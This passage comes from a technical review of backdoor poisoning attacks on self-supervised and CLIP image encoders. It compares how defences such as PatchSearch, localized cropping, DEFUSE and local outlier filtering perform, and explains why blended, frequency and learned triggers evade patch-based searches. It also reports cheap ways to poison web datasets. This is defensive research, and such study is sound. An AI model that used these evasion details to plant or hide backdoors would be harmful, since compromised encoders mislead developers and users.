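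Suppose a poisoned image shows a hunting dog and a coloured trigger square in a kitchen, and k-means puts it in a cluster of kitchen images. PatchSearch then runs Grad-CAM on the image's similarity to the cluster's centre. The heatmap is likely to peak on a worktop, so the candidate window would miss the trigger.

Even a window that happened to contain the square would get a low score. Pasting the square on the flip test images would move them towards hunting dogs, but the poison score counts only images that move into the kitchen cluster. Because the scores are low, PatchSearch may also drop the cluster early.

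Even if the 650 poisoned images were scattered evenly over all clusters, PatchSearch would still sample and score about 40 of them by chance, twice as many as it needs to fill the top 20. Most of the harm to the search would therefore come from the wrong windows and low scores.

PoisonCAM might avoid one of these problems, because its score counts moves to any other cluster. But it looks for the trigger by hiding parts of the image, and hiding the square may not move a kitchen picture away from the other kitchens. Qian and colleagues tested pasted patches on ImageNet-100 and STL-10, so their results do not show whether the method would work here.

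There is also evidence against scattering. CorruptEncoder's trigger sends about 90% of test images to the target class whatever they show, which suggests that it outweighs the rest of the image. Dai and colleagues observed that images with a trigger lie close together regardless of their original class. If the same were true of the poisoned training images, they would share clusters and PatchSearch should find them.

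The two observations may be compatible, because a poisoned training image in CorruptEncoder looks quite different from a test image with a patch on it. The training image contains a pasted-in object as well as the trigger. MoCo v2 also pushes the embeddings of different training images apart, and the differences between their scenes make them easy to separate. Finally, the downstream classifier chooses among only 100 classes, while k-means divides the training set into 1,000 clusters, so the poisoned images could all be classified as hunting dogs and still belong to many clusters.

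The reused objects are another possible explanation. With three source pictures and 650 poisoned images, each cut-out dog appears more than 200 times. The encoder can learn to recognise a dog that always looks the same, just as it learns to recognise the patch. Clusters might then form around each cut-out, and Grad-CAM would highlight the dog instead of the trigger. The published measurements don't distinguish this explanation from scattering.

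Zhang and colleagues may also have meant the background inside the candidate windows. Their trigger is 40 pixels wide, so it fills only 44% of PatchSearch's default 60-pixel window, and the background in the rest of the window differs from scene to scene. This is unlikely to make the search fail, because PatchSearch stopped Wang and colleagues' attacks, which used an even smaller trigger, a sixth of the image's width or about 37 pixels in a 224-pixel image.

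The recall of 37% suggests that few of the poison classifier's 20 training patches showed the trigger. The classifier itself, which is the final step, is probably not the cause, because it trains on candidate triggers pasted on pictures of every kind and should still work on unfamiliar scenes. The share of poisoned images among the top 20 would confirm or rule out a shortage of trigger patches, but Zhang and colleagues report only the final removal rates.

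### The choice of search encoder

Zhang and colleagues do not say which encoder or settings they used for PatchSearch. Their default encoder is a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2, which Tejankar and colleagues gave up in favour of a ViT-B for the search. If Zhang and colleagues used their default here too, the comparison puts PatchSearch at a disadvantage.

The result for the pasted-patch attack supports the same conclusion. PatchSearch removed 83.7% of the poisoned images, well below the 98% to 99% in the original tests, leaving about 106 instead of about ten. The figures also seem to come from a single target category, since the attack success rates printed beside them match those for African hunting dog. Qian and colleagues' re-run showed that PatchSearch's results can vary greatly between targets.

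A poor choice of encoder does not fully explain the 37.1%, however. The original search failed on MoCo v2 because the backdoors were too weak to detect, but CorruptEncoder's backdoor was strong. PatchSearch did worse on the attack that succeeded 89.9% of the time than on the one that succeeded 14.3% of the time, the opposite of what we would expect if weak backdoors were the problem. Repeating the search with a ViT-B would show how much the encoder matters. Zhang and colleagues report that CorruptEncoder works on several architectures, so a ViT-B should learn the backdoor.

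### Noisy Alignment

Noisy Alignment, an attack Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, also uses composite images and mismatched crops. It places the trigger on an unrelated image and combines that image with one of the target category. Training then teaches the encoder to associate the trigger with the target and to ignore everything else in an image that contains the trigger.

The attack succeeded 84.8% of the time on MoCo v2 and 97.1% of the time on SimSiam, which pulls matching views together without pushing other images apart. It used about 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100 and the same 50-pixel patches that Saha and colleagues had used. Dai and colleagues found that the attack's success depends little on the dataset or training method, so it appears more dependable than CorruptEncoder.

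Chen and colleagues ran PatchSearch against it and measured the outcome.

| Training method | Images deleted | Recall | Precision | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PatchSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 38,710 | 46.3% | 0.8% | 84.8% | 61.0% |
| SimSiam | 28,666 | 49.1% | 1.2% | 97.1% | 77.1% |

These results are very poor. For MoCo v2, PatchSearch deleted about 30% of the training set and caught 46% of the poisoned images, while deleting the same number of images at random would have caught about 30%. For SimSiam, it deleted about 23% of the images and caught 49% of the poisoned ones.

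PatchSearch deleted several times as many images here as it did even from clean data in the original tests, which suggests that it found the wrong patches. The poison classifier had probably learned to recognise something common in ordinary photographs.

As with CorruptEncoder, the reason is unclear. The results are labelled only "MoCo" and "SimSiam", so Chen and colleagues may have searched with the same kinds of encoder they attacked, without trying a ViT-B. But both backdoors were strong, and according to the theory behind the attack, triggered images should gather tightly around the target category. Their plots of the embedding space also show poisoned samples staying separate from clean ones late in training. That should help a cluster-based search, unless the composite training images behave differently from single pictures with a patch.

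Like PatchSearch, DeDe struggled. This detector, designed for self-supervised encoders, scored 0.58 against Noisy Alignment on ImageNet-100, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.87 on the smaller images of CIFAR-10.

Several members of the same group later developed *DEFUSE* (Chen and colleagues), a detector that does not look for a patch. It trains an image generator to reconstruct a picture from its embedding and uses a second encoder to compare the reconstruction with the original. A clean photograph of a laptop should be reconstructed as a laptop, while one with a trigger tends to produce the attacker's target or a meaningless image. The method checks inputs to an encoder that has already been trained. Cleaning a training set with it might be harder, because a composite that actually shows a hunting dog could produce a reconstruction that looks right.

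### Removal rates and retrained encoders

To judge whether a filter stopped the attack, the developer needs to know how often the trigger works on an encoder trained on the remaining images. The filter's removal rate does not show this, because the result depends on how many poisoned images are left, how potent they are and how many clean images the filter deleted.

The number of poisoned images PatchSearch misses can be a poor guide to how well the attack works after cleaning. In Qian and colleagues' re-run, PatchSearch missed more than twice as many poisoned images for ambulance as for laptop, yet the laptop attack remained far more successful.

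Wang and colleagues measured attack success after the defence but did not report how many poisoned images PatchSearch removed. Chen and colleagues reported both. Zhang and colleagues reported only the removal rates, so the 37.1% for CorruptEncoder is not evidence of how well a retrained encoder would resist the attack.

Removing 37.1% of CorruptEncoder's 650 poisoned images leaves about 409, or at least 0.3% of the remaining training set. At a rough guess, this would not weaken the attack much, because Zhang and colleagues found that its success rises quickly with the poison rate and then levels off. The pasted-patch attack has 106 images left, which is not far above the number at which it fades out on MoCo v2, so the retrained encoder might well have been close to safe.

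The Noisy Alignment results support this guess about CorruptEncoder. On MoCo v2, PatchSearch removed 301 poisoned images but left about 349 among some 88,000, which lowered the poison rate from 0.5% to 0.4%. The rate fell so little because the filter also deleted clean images.

Noisy Alignment still succeeds more than half the time at a poison rate of 0.2%, or about 250 poisoned images in a training set of 127,000. A filter could therefore remove 60% of the poisoned images and no clean ones, and still leave a working backdoor. Deleting more than 38,000 images should also make the encoder less accurate, but Chen and colleagues do not report its accuracy after the defence.

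### Localized cropping

A developer can counter attacks that depend on mismatched crops without finding any poisoned images. Zhang and colleagues proposed localized cropping, which takes the two views of each training image from neighbouring regions. It makes the first crop at random, enlarges that region by a fraction $\delta$ and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region. The two views then tend to show the same content, whether that is the object, the trigger or neither, so the encoder has little opportunity to learn to associate the object with the trigger.

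With $\delta = 0.2$, localized cropping reduced CorruptEncoder's success from 89.9% to 0.9%. It also stopped the improved version of the attack, which had succeeded 97.8% of the time. But it lowered the encoder's accuracy from 60.8% to 56.2% even when there was no attack. Random crops from distant parts of an image teach the encoder that a dog's head and tail belong together, and neighbouring crops do this less well.

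A larger $\delta$ restores the accuracy but lets the attack back in, as these results on poisoned data show.

| $\delta$ | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 61.0% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary random cropping | 61.2% | 89.9% |

None of these settings both keeps full accuracy and stops the attack. Distillation did slightly better when given clean images equal to 20% of the training set, with 58.7% accuracy and 1.0% attack success. With only 5%, its accuracy fell to 49.4%, well below that of localized cropping, which needs no trusted data.

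Chen and colleagues tested a cruder version of the same idea against Noisy Alignment. They required every crop to cover at least 80% of the picture, instead of the usual 20%, so that both views would nearly always show both halves of a composite. Attack success fell from 82.3% to 0.5%, but accuracy also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%. With random cropping turned off, attack success was 0.9% and accuracy was 36.1%. Localized cropping reduces accuracy much less, probably because it still allows small crops and only keeps them close together. It should also work against Noisy Alignment, which depends on the same mismatch, but neither group tested this.

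Localized cropping is not a substitute for PatchSearch. Zhang and colleagues tested it only against their own attacks, and it may do nothing against the pasted-patch attack, which seems to work because both views contain the same easily recognised patch. Localized cropping could even strengthen that attack, because neighbouring crops are more likely to share the patch. A developer who wants protection from both kinds of attack could search for pasted patches first, then train the final encoder with localized cropping and accept the loss of four or five points. The search encoder would still need ordinary cropping to learn the backdoor.

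## Triggers spread across the whole image

Nearly all the attacks described so far put their trigger in a small square, which is the case Tejankar and colleagues designed PatchSearch to handle. They warn in their conclusion that assuming a patch smaller than the objects of interest "may limit its effectiveness against future attacks". A trigger with no particular location is a harder problem than a large patch, since PatchSearch worked against patches 100 pixels wide and against five copies of a patch on one image.

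### Blended, frequency and learned triggers

The simplest such trigger is a faint second picture laid over the photograph, like a reflection in a shop window. It changes every pixel slightly.

CTRL, introduced by Li, Pang and colleagues in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, changes an image's frequencies instead. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad shading to fine texture. CTRL strengthens a few of the fine waves in the colour channels and leaves brightness alone, because people are poor at seeing small changes in colour. This adds a regular ripple across the whole image, which stays invisible even when its difference from the original is magnified 20 times.

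The ripple also survives random cropping because every crop contains some of it, whereas a crop can easily miss a patch. When Li and colleagues placed a patch in the lower right corner of every poisoned image, the attack did no better than chance.

A third kind of trigger is learned. The best-known example is BLTO, from *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It uses a network that changes each pixel of an image by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker tunes this network against a stand-in encoder so that changed images stay close to the target category despite cropping, colour shifts and blur. The trigger differs from image to image. When the target was nautilus, one example had tentacle-like shapes all over the picture. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) also generates a separate trigger for each image, but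 its attacker trains the encoder, so filtering a training set would not help.

### Why a faint ripple can work

Li and colleagues explain CTRL by treating the embedding of a triggered image as a mixture. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of the clean image, $f(r)$ that of the trigger and $\alpha$ the trigger's weight, between 0 and 1, then

$$f(x \oplus r) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

Real encoders follow this rule only approximately. Training pulls together two views of each poisoned picture. With a plus sign for the second view, their similarity is

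$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\big]$$

For a poisoned Rottweiler picture, the first term compares dog with dog and the second compares ripple with ripple. The last term creates the backdoor by comparing dog with ripple. The total can approach its maximum only if the ripple's embedding moves towards those of the Rottweilers.

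Li and colleagues then derive a lower bound on the average similarity between a triggered image of another class and a clean image of the target class:

$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how far training falls short of matching the two views perfectly. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.04 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.40 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and slightly negative at $\alpha = 0.95$. A very weak trigger barely changes an image, while a very strong one obscures the rest of the picture and loses its link to the target.

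Their measurements on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern. They took the 100 nearest neighbours of each triggered image and counted how many belonged to the target class. As the trigger grew stronger, the share from the target class rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. Attack success rose and fell in the same way, with a lag.

### A rippled Rottweiler in PatchSearch

We mostly have to infer where PatchSearch would go wrong on an image covered by a trigger, because the only direct test counts just the images PatchSearch removed. One example is a Rottweiler picture covered in CTRL's ripple, one of 650 in ImageNet-100.

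Clustering is probably not the weak step, although CTRL does defeat methods that try to separate poisoned from clean images within a class. Li and colleagues gave Activation Clustering the labels it needs, and it still failed to identify the target class. They also tested SCAn, which looks for statistical anomalies in a class's embeddings. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, SCAn detected 28% of CTRL's triggered images, compared with 97% for a patch trigger in a supervised network.

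PatchSearch has an easier task at this stage because it only needs to draw some poisoned images from each cluster. If the 650 poisoned Rottweiler images mix completely with the 650 clean ones, each of the ten or so Rottweiler clusters is half poisoned. At two images per cluster, PatchSearch would score about ten poisoned images in the first round alone.

The problem more likely starts with the window. It is 60 pixels wide, so it can hold a whole 50-pixel patch, but it covers only about 7% of a 224-pixel image and therefore only about 7% of the ripple. The ripple also doesn't make any one spot stand out in the heatmap, so the heatmap may well peak on the dog's head.

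PatchSearch then pastes this piece of head, with its bit of ripple, onto the flip test images, leaving 93% of each image free of the trigger. The effect can be roughly predicted from the mixture rule. A flip test image starts close to its own cluster centre. If the embeddings of unrelated things are orthogonal, as they nearly are in high-dimensional spaces, the pasted image's similarity to that centre is proportional to $1-\alpha$ and its similarity to the poisoned cluster is proportional to at most $\alpha$, so it changes cluster only if $\alpha$ is greater than one half. A coloured square can apparently reach this weight with 5% of the picture because it is so conspicuous, but a small tile of invisible ripple probably cannot.

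The defender also sees only the weak version of the trigger. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a ripple as strong as the one in the training images fooled the classifier 36% of the time, even though it covered the whole picture. A ripple five times as strong fooled it 99% of the time. An attacker can save the stronger ripple for use after training, while PatchSearch has to cut its candidate trigger out of the training images.

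CTRL's pattern repeats, which could help the defender. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) lists a trigger window of 32 pixels among the recommended settings. If the pattern starts again every 32 pixels, a 60-pixel tile contains at least one full repeat. However, Li and colleagues shrank the ImageNet-100 pictures to 64 pixels, and a tile of the same proportions would then be only 17 pixels wide. The encoder has also learned the trigger from crops that the pattern fills completely, which look quite different from a clean photograph with a tile in the middle. The defender gets no such help with BLTO, because its trigger depends on the image, and a piece cut from a picture of a Rottweiler may have no effect on a picture of a bus.

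A larger window would capture more of the trigger, but also more of the dog. The rule for choosing the window size selects one at which a few images stand out, but with a spread-out trigger there may be no such size. The rule would still return a size, perhaps one at which a few harmless but influential textures score well.

The poison classifier would then learn to recognise those textures. Even 20 windows cut from poisoned images might not teach it the trigger. PatchSearch resizes the patches before pasting them, which changes the spacing of a ripple, and its strong augmentations include blur, which can erase fine detail. The classifier could still separate pasted from unpasted images by the dog's head, without learning anything about the trigger.

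PoisonCAM would face a similar problem, because a 60-pixel black square leaves 93% of the ripple visible. The image would probably stay in its cluster wherever PoisonCAM placed the square, or move most when the square covered the dog's head.

### The blended-trigger test

The direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who made a version of CorruptEncoder with a blended trigger. PatchSearch removed 17 of the 650 poisoned images, which they report as 2.7%, compared with 37.1% when the same attack used a patch.

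Deleting images at random would have done about as well. PatchSearch deleted about 5% of the images in an unpoisoned training set, and a random 5% would have included about 30 of the 650 poisoned images here. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many images PatchSearch deleted in this experiment, but the result is consistent with its classifier having learned to recognise something other than the trigger.

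The blended trigger covered only about half the image. CorruptEncoder pastes an object into a scene about twice the object's size, and the trigger filled the area beside the object. A 60-pixel window could therefore hold about 14% of the trigger, twice the share given above. This suggests that a trigger can escape PatchSearch without covering the whole image.

The attack succeeded 71.7% of the time with no defence, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure its success rate again after filtering. Since 633 poisoned images remained, a new encoder should be about as vulnerable as the old one, unless the filter also deleted many important clean images.

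The blending probably explains the drop from 37.1% to 2.7%, but not all of the low figure, because CorruptEncoder's unusual scenes were already hard for PatchSearch. A poor choice of search encoder may also have hurt PatchSearch's results, as it may have in the patch version of the test. A cleaner test would blend the trigger into ordinary pictures of the target category and search with a ViT-B.

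### How strong CTRL and BLTO are

Sun and colleagues compared the pasted patch, CTRL and BLTO on ImageNet-100 with nautilus as the target. They poisoned the entire nautilus category, which is 1% of the training set. The table gives attack success rates.

| Training method | Clean encoder | Pasted patch | CTRL | BLTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 1.1% | 6.2% | 46.6% | 96.5% |
| BYOL | 1.0% | 13.9% | 43.2% | 99.8% |
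| SimSiam | 1.0% | 13.1% | 35.6% | 98.6% |

Other groups found that CTRL succeeds more often than the patch, by varying margins. Li and colleagues, also at a 1% poison rate, measured success rates of 20.4% to 39.2% for CTRL and 5.5% to 10.2% for the patch on small ImageNet-100 images. Zhang and colleagues used MoCo v2, a 0.5% poison rate and four target classes, and measured 19.3% to 37.8% for CTRL and 8.0% to 18.3% for the patch.

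The patch looks weaker in these comparisons than in the tests by Tejankar and colleagues, where it succeeded 42% of the time on BYOL at half the poison rate Sun and colleagues used. The studies used different target categories and training settings, so only the comparisons within each study are reliable.

CTRL's success can depend on whether the developer blurs the training images. When Sun and colleagues added blur to SimSiam's augmentations, CTRL's success rate fell from 35.6% to 1.0%, while BLTO's stayed at 99%. The encoder attacked with CTRL lost 2.6 points of accuracy on clean images, so blur could defend against CTRL with fairly little loss of accuracy. But the defence isn't dependable, because CTRL still worked in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with MoCo v2, which also blurs its training images. They used a higher trigger strength than Li and colleagues' default, which may be why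 the trigger survived.

Another option is to add random noise to the training images. Li and colleagues found that moderate noise did not stop CTRL, while stronger noise reduced its success rate to 16% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

Blur also creates a risk for PatchSearch. A search encoder trained with blur may never learn the ripple, while a final encoder trained without blur does. The search would then find nothing, and the developer would train a backdoored encoder on the same data. Using the same augmentations for both encoders would avoid this mismatch, but PatchSearch would still be checking small windows for a trigger that covers the whole image.

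BLTO transfers to other architectures. When tuned against a ResNet-34, it succeeded 82.7% of the time on a small vision transformer, so a ViT-B search encoder would probably learn the backdoor too. But the attack is less stable than the table suggests. When Sun and colleagues varied SimCLR's constant $\tau$ on CIFAR-10, the success rate ranged from 10% to 82%, never reaching the 91% in their main comparison.

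None of this shows that CTRL or BLTO evades a patch search, and a strong backdoor can even make the search easier. Li and colleagues did not test CTRL against PatchSearch or PoisonCAM. Sun and colleagues tested BLTO against seven other defences, and two of those results are relevant here.

One of the seven, ASSET, tries to make a network behave differently on poisoned and clean training images so that they can be separated. It does not assume the trigger is a patch, but on CIFAR-10 it caught only 5.4% of BLTO's poisoned images and flagged 32.2% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing. The other, distillation, had almost erased the pasted-patch backdoor when given 5% of the data as clean images. When Sun and colleagues gave it the entire clean CIFAR-10 training set, BLTO's success rate fell only from 90.3% to 81.1%. Perhaps a trigger that resembles the target's own features survives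 because the student learns those features from clean images.

### Repainting regions and rebuilding images

Some defences from 2026 try to handle triggers of many shapes. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, proposed TRIM, which protects a supervised classifier that has already been trained. TRIM divides each incoming image into regions that follow the outlines of objects and textures, rather than into squares whose width must be guessed. It repaints one region at a time with an inpainting program and marks each region whose repainting changes the classifier's answer. It then repaints all the marked regions in the original image and classifies the result.

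Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM on blended, scattered and multiple triggers, among others, and report attack success rates as low as 1.16%. But the method looks for a trigger in particular regions, and it skips very large regions because repainting the main object would change the model's output even without a trigger. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also acknowledge that when an image contains two triggers, removing the weaker one may have no effect while the stronger one remains. A ripple across the whole image should cause the same difficulty, since repainting one region leaves the ripple everywhere else.

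DEFUSE, the detector by Chen and colleagues that rebuilds an image from its embedding, does not look for regions at all. Write $G(f(x))$ for the picture that the generator produces from the embedding $f(x)$, and $\phi$ for a second, trusted encoder. The score is

$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\ \phi(G(f(x)))\big)$$

A low score means the rebuilt picture shows something different from the original, wherever the trigger is. The comparison has to be based on content because an embedding does not contain enough detail to restore the exact pixels. Chen and colleagues found that comparing pixels worked much less well.

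DEFUSE was tested on both subtle attacks, using an image–text encoder for CTRL. The test sets appear to contain equal numbers of triggered and clean images.

| Attack | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| CTRL | 75.5% | 77.0% |
| BLTO | 86.8% | 81.4% |

The spread-out triggers were about as easy to detect as the patch, which one would hope for from a method that ignores location. An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can add noise that makes the rebuilt picture match better. This lowered DEFUSE's score for ranking triggered images below clean ones from good to a mediocre 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding random noise to the images brought the score back up to 0.90.

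These rates would be too poor for cleaning a training set directly. For CTRL, they imply that DEFUSE flags about 23% of clean images. On ImageNet-100 with 650 poisoned images, it would catch about 490 of them and delete some 28,500 clean ones, for a precision below 2%. The real figures could be worse, because if the generator rebuilds a rippled image of a Rottweiler as a Rottweiler, there is no mismatch for DEFUSE to flag.

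Chen and colleagues tested DEFUSE as a training-set filter on pasted patches, with 1% of the data poisoned and deletions limited to 10%. DEFUSE found 43.8% of the poisoned images, and attack success barely changed. When they used its results, along with 10,000 clean images, to train another classifier, recall rose to 99.8% and attack success fell to 0.1%. The same step raised PatchSearch's recall from 23.1% to 98.3%.

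Combining DEFUSE with a classifier seems worth trying for spread-out triggers, because the classifier could learn from whole images instead of cut-out windows. Chen and colleagues state that PatchSearch fails when the trigger is not a visible patch, but they left CTRL and BLTO out of this filtering test. They included BadCLIP, an attack on image–text encoders that uses adversarial noise as its trigger, and PatchSearch with the extra classifier found only 17.8% of its poisoned images. The noise may not be the cause, since PatchSearch found only 26.9% of the poisoned images from another image–text attack that used an ordinary 50-pixel patch.

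## Local outlier filtering in image–text training sets

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) filter poisoned data without looking for a patch. As in PatchSearch, they train an encoder on the poisoned data, delete suspicious samples and retrain, but they score each sample only by how isolated its embedding is compared with those around it. They developed the method for CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. An attacker can backdoor CLIP with a much smaller share of poisoned images than in the ImageNet-100 tests.

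### Poison in captioned data

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, moving each image's embedding towards the embedding of its caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. The trained model can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana", one per class, and picking the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples.

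Captions work partly like labels, so poisoned images don't have to show the attacker's target. An attacker targeting bananas can put the trigger on any picture and give it a caption about bananas. Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested this in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* on Conceptual Captions 3M, a collection of about 3 million captioned web images. Putting a 16-pixel patch on 300 of them, or 0.01%, produced a backdoor that worked about half the time. Pairs of images with the patch had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.1 for pairs of ordinary images, a gap of about five standard deviations.

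They also tried poisoning 75 images, or 0.0025% of the training set. The gap shrank to about 2.5 standard deviations when the patch was always in the same corner, and there was almost no effect when its position was random. In training sets of up to a million images, 75 poisoned images with the patch in a fixed position worked as well as 300, but the effect weakened at two and three million. A rate of 0.0025% therefore seems close to the minimum for an attack of this kind on 3 million images.

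Low poisoning rates are also the most realistic. Web datasets are often lists of links, and an attacker can buy expired domains that the links still point to. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of such a dataset costs about $10, while poisoning 0.1% costs about $10,000.

### Comparing distances between neighbours

After training CLIP on the suspect data, Huang and colleagues compare each image with a random batch of 2,048 image–caption pairs. The simplest score is the distance from the image's embedding to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, with $k = 16$ by default. Poisoned images tend to have a large distance. So do clean images of unusual subjects, though, and the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by dividing the distance by the same distance measured at each neighbour:

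$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding to be scored, $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours, and $d_k$ is the distance from a point to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. A score near 1 means $q$ lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and a higher score means its region is sparser than theirs.

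A ratio of distances understates the difference in density. On a flat surface, a circle with twice the radius has four times the area, and in $m$ dimensions a ball with twice the radius has $2^m$ times the volume. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, therefore raise each ratio to the local dimension of the data around the neighbour. Their score is called DAO:

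$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{m_o}$$

The exponent $m_o$ estimates how quickly the number of points grows with distance from $o$. If doubling the radius includes eight times as many points, the local dimension is $\ln 8/\ln 2 = 3$, even if the embeddings have 1,024 coordinates. SLOF is the special case in which every exponent is 1.

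The table shows an example with invented numbers, using $k = 2$ and a local dimension of 4.

| Image | Distance to its 2nd neighbour | Same distance for its two neighbours | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.90 | 0.60 and 0.50 | 1.65 | 7.8 |
| Clean | 0.55 | 0.50 and 0.60 | 1.01 | 1.1 |

DAO widens the gap but leaves the order unchanged. The exponent affects the ranking mainly when some parts of the data have a higher dimension than others. Anderberg and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two clusters. DAO and SLOF were equally accurate when both clusters had eight dimensions, and DAO became more accurate than SLOF as the clusters' dimensions diverged.

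### Detection across trigger types

Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million of the 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions, because many links had expired. They poisoned this set with several triggers, usually with "banana" as the target, and trained CLIP with either a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B as its image encoder. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

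Most triggers in the table change the whole picture. Nashville applies a photo filter, WaNet distorts the image subtly, Blend overlays a transparent Hello Kitty picture, and SIG adds a periodic pattern. In the "matching captions" row, the attacker puts the patch only on images whose captions already mention the target. The last two rows use the patch, Nashville and WaNet together.

| Trigger | Poison rate | Attack success, ResNet-50 | AUC of DAO, ResNet-50 | Attack success, ViT-B | AUC of DAO, ViT-B | AUC of plain distance, ViT-B |
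|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% (ViT-B 0.1%) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| Patch, matching captions | 0.07% | 95.0% | 97.1% | 19.0% | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Nashville | 0.1% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 41.4% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 83.8% | 99.9% | 12.2% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| Blend | 0.1% | 75.9% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 84.5% | 99.7% |
| SIG | 0.1% | 67.3% | 99.7% | 82.9% | 96.1% | 99.3% |
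| BLTO | 0.1% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 13.2% | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | 79.5% | 99.7% | 28.5% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 74.7% | 98.8% | 36.2% | 86.8% | 78.3% |

With ResNet-50, the filter detected whole-image triggers as easily as the patch, which is its main advantage over a patch search. DAO and SLOF never differed by more than 0.04 points, so the added exponent made no practical difference. With ViT-B, DAO was often worse than the plain distance, especially for Blend.

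Huang and colleagues suggest searching with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data. Tejankar and colleagues also cleaned data with one encoder to train another, but they had to switch from a ResNet-18 to a ViT-B. A search encoder that works well for one filter may therefore work poorly for another.

Other detectors did worse overall. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which flags the samples that a network learns fastest, reached an AUC of 28% to 64% with ResNet-50. The detection step of SafeCLIP, a training method for CLIP, reached 46% to 86%. Cognitive Distillation, which finds the smallest part of an image that preserves the network's output, came close to DAO on most triggers but scored 49% on the patch with matching captions. It also took 11 hours, while the distance-based methods took about 15 minutes on the same four graphics cards. These times exclude training CLIP,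 which took about 100 GPU-hours.

An AUC of 99.9% still allows many false alarms when poison is this rare. At a threshold that catches 95% of the images with the patch, DAO flags 0.28% of the clean images. In a set of 2.3 million pairs with 230 poisoned ones, it would catch about 219 of them and delete some 6,400 clean pairs, a precision of about 3%. The loss is negligible for training, but a developer who wanted to see the trigger would have to find it among thousands of harmless images.

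Detection with ResNet-50 also remained effective on two other web collections, CC12M and RedCaps. The patch with matching captions was again the hardest to find, with an AUC of 89.7% on CC12M and 89.1% on RedCaps.

### Deleting outliers and retraining

Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained new ResNet-50 models on the rest. Attack success fell to 0.6% or less for the patch (with either kind of caption), WaNet, Blend, SIG, and three triggers with one target. It was still 9.6% for Nashville and 15.0% for three triggers with several targets. Adding a self-supervised loss on the images during retraining reduced these two rates to 0.3% and 0.2%.

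They also tried smaller deletions and found that deleting 1% stopped the patch. They conclude that 5% is enough for the other kinds of trigger, which seems slightly optimistic for Nashville and for several targets, since those attacks partly survived even a 10% deletion.

Deleting 5% removes 115,000 pairs to eliminate at most 2,300 poisoned ones, but accuracy fell only slightly. In the patch experiment, deleting 10% lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 17.0% to 16.2%. The average accuracy of linear classifiers on seven datasets fell from 57.9% to 57.7%. The largest drop in that average was about three points, for three triggers with one target.

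Removing outliers does little harm, partly because many of them are useless for training. Some were placeholder images with the text "this image is no longer available", still paired with the missing photograph's caption.

The filter also found a backdoor that apparently nobody had planted. Conceptual Captions contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues suspected that models had learned the cake as a trigger, so they used an optimiser to find a pattern that would move other images towards that caption. The pattern changed the classification of 92% of ImageNet test images on their own model. A pattern found the same way on a publicly released CLIP model, trained on CC12M, succeeded 99% of the time. To check that the optimiser could not do this for any caption, they ran it twice with great white shark as the target,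 and those patterns succeeded only 45% and 13% of the time.

### Sparse in a sample, crowded in the full set

Local outlier filtering relies on poisoned images having unusually distant neighbours, while PatchSearch relies on them clustering together. These assumptions seem to conflict, especially since Carlini and Terzis found that images with the trigger are very similar to one another. Huang and colleagues likewise describe the poisoned images as tightly clustered and far from clean data.

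Both can be true because the outlier filter processes the data in random batches of only 2,048 pairs. At a poison rate of 0.01%, such a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image usually has only clean neighbours, all of them far away. If the filter compared it with the whole dataset, its 16 nearest neighbours would probably all be poisoned and very close, with equally close neighbours of their own. Its SLOF would then be near 1, like that of an ordinary image. The method therefore seems to work because it uses random batches, which also save time.

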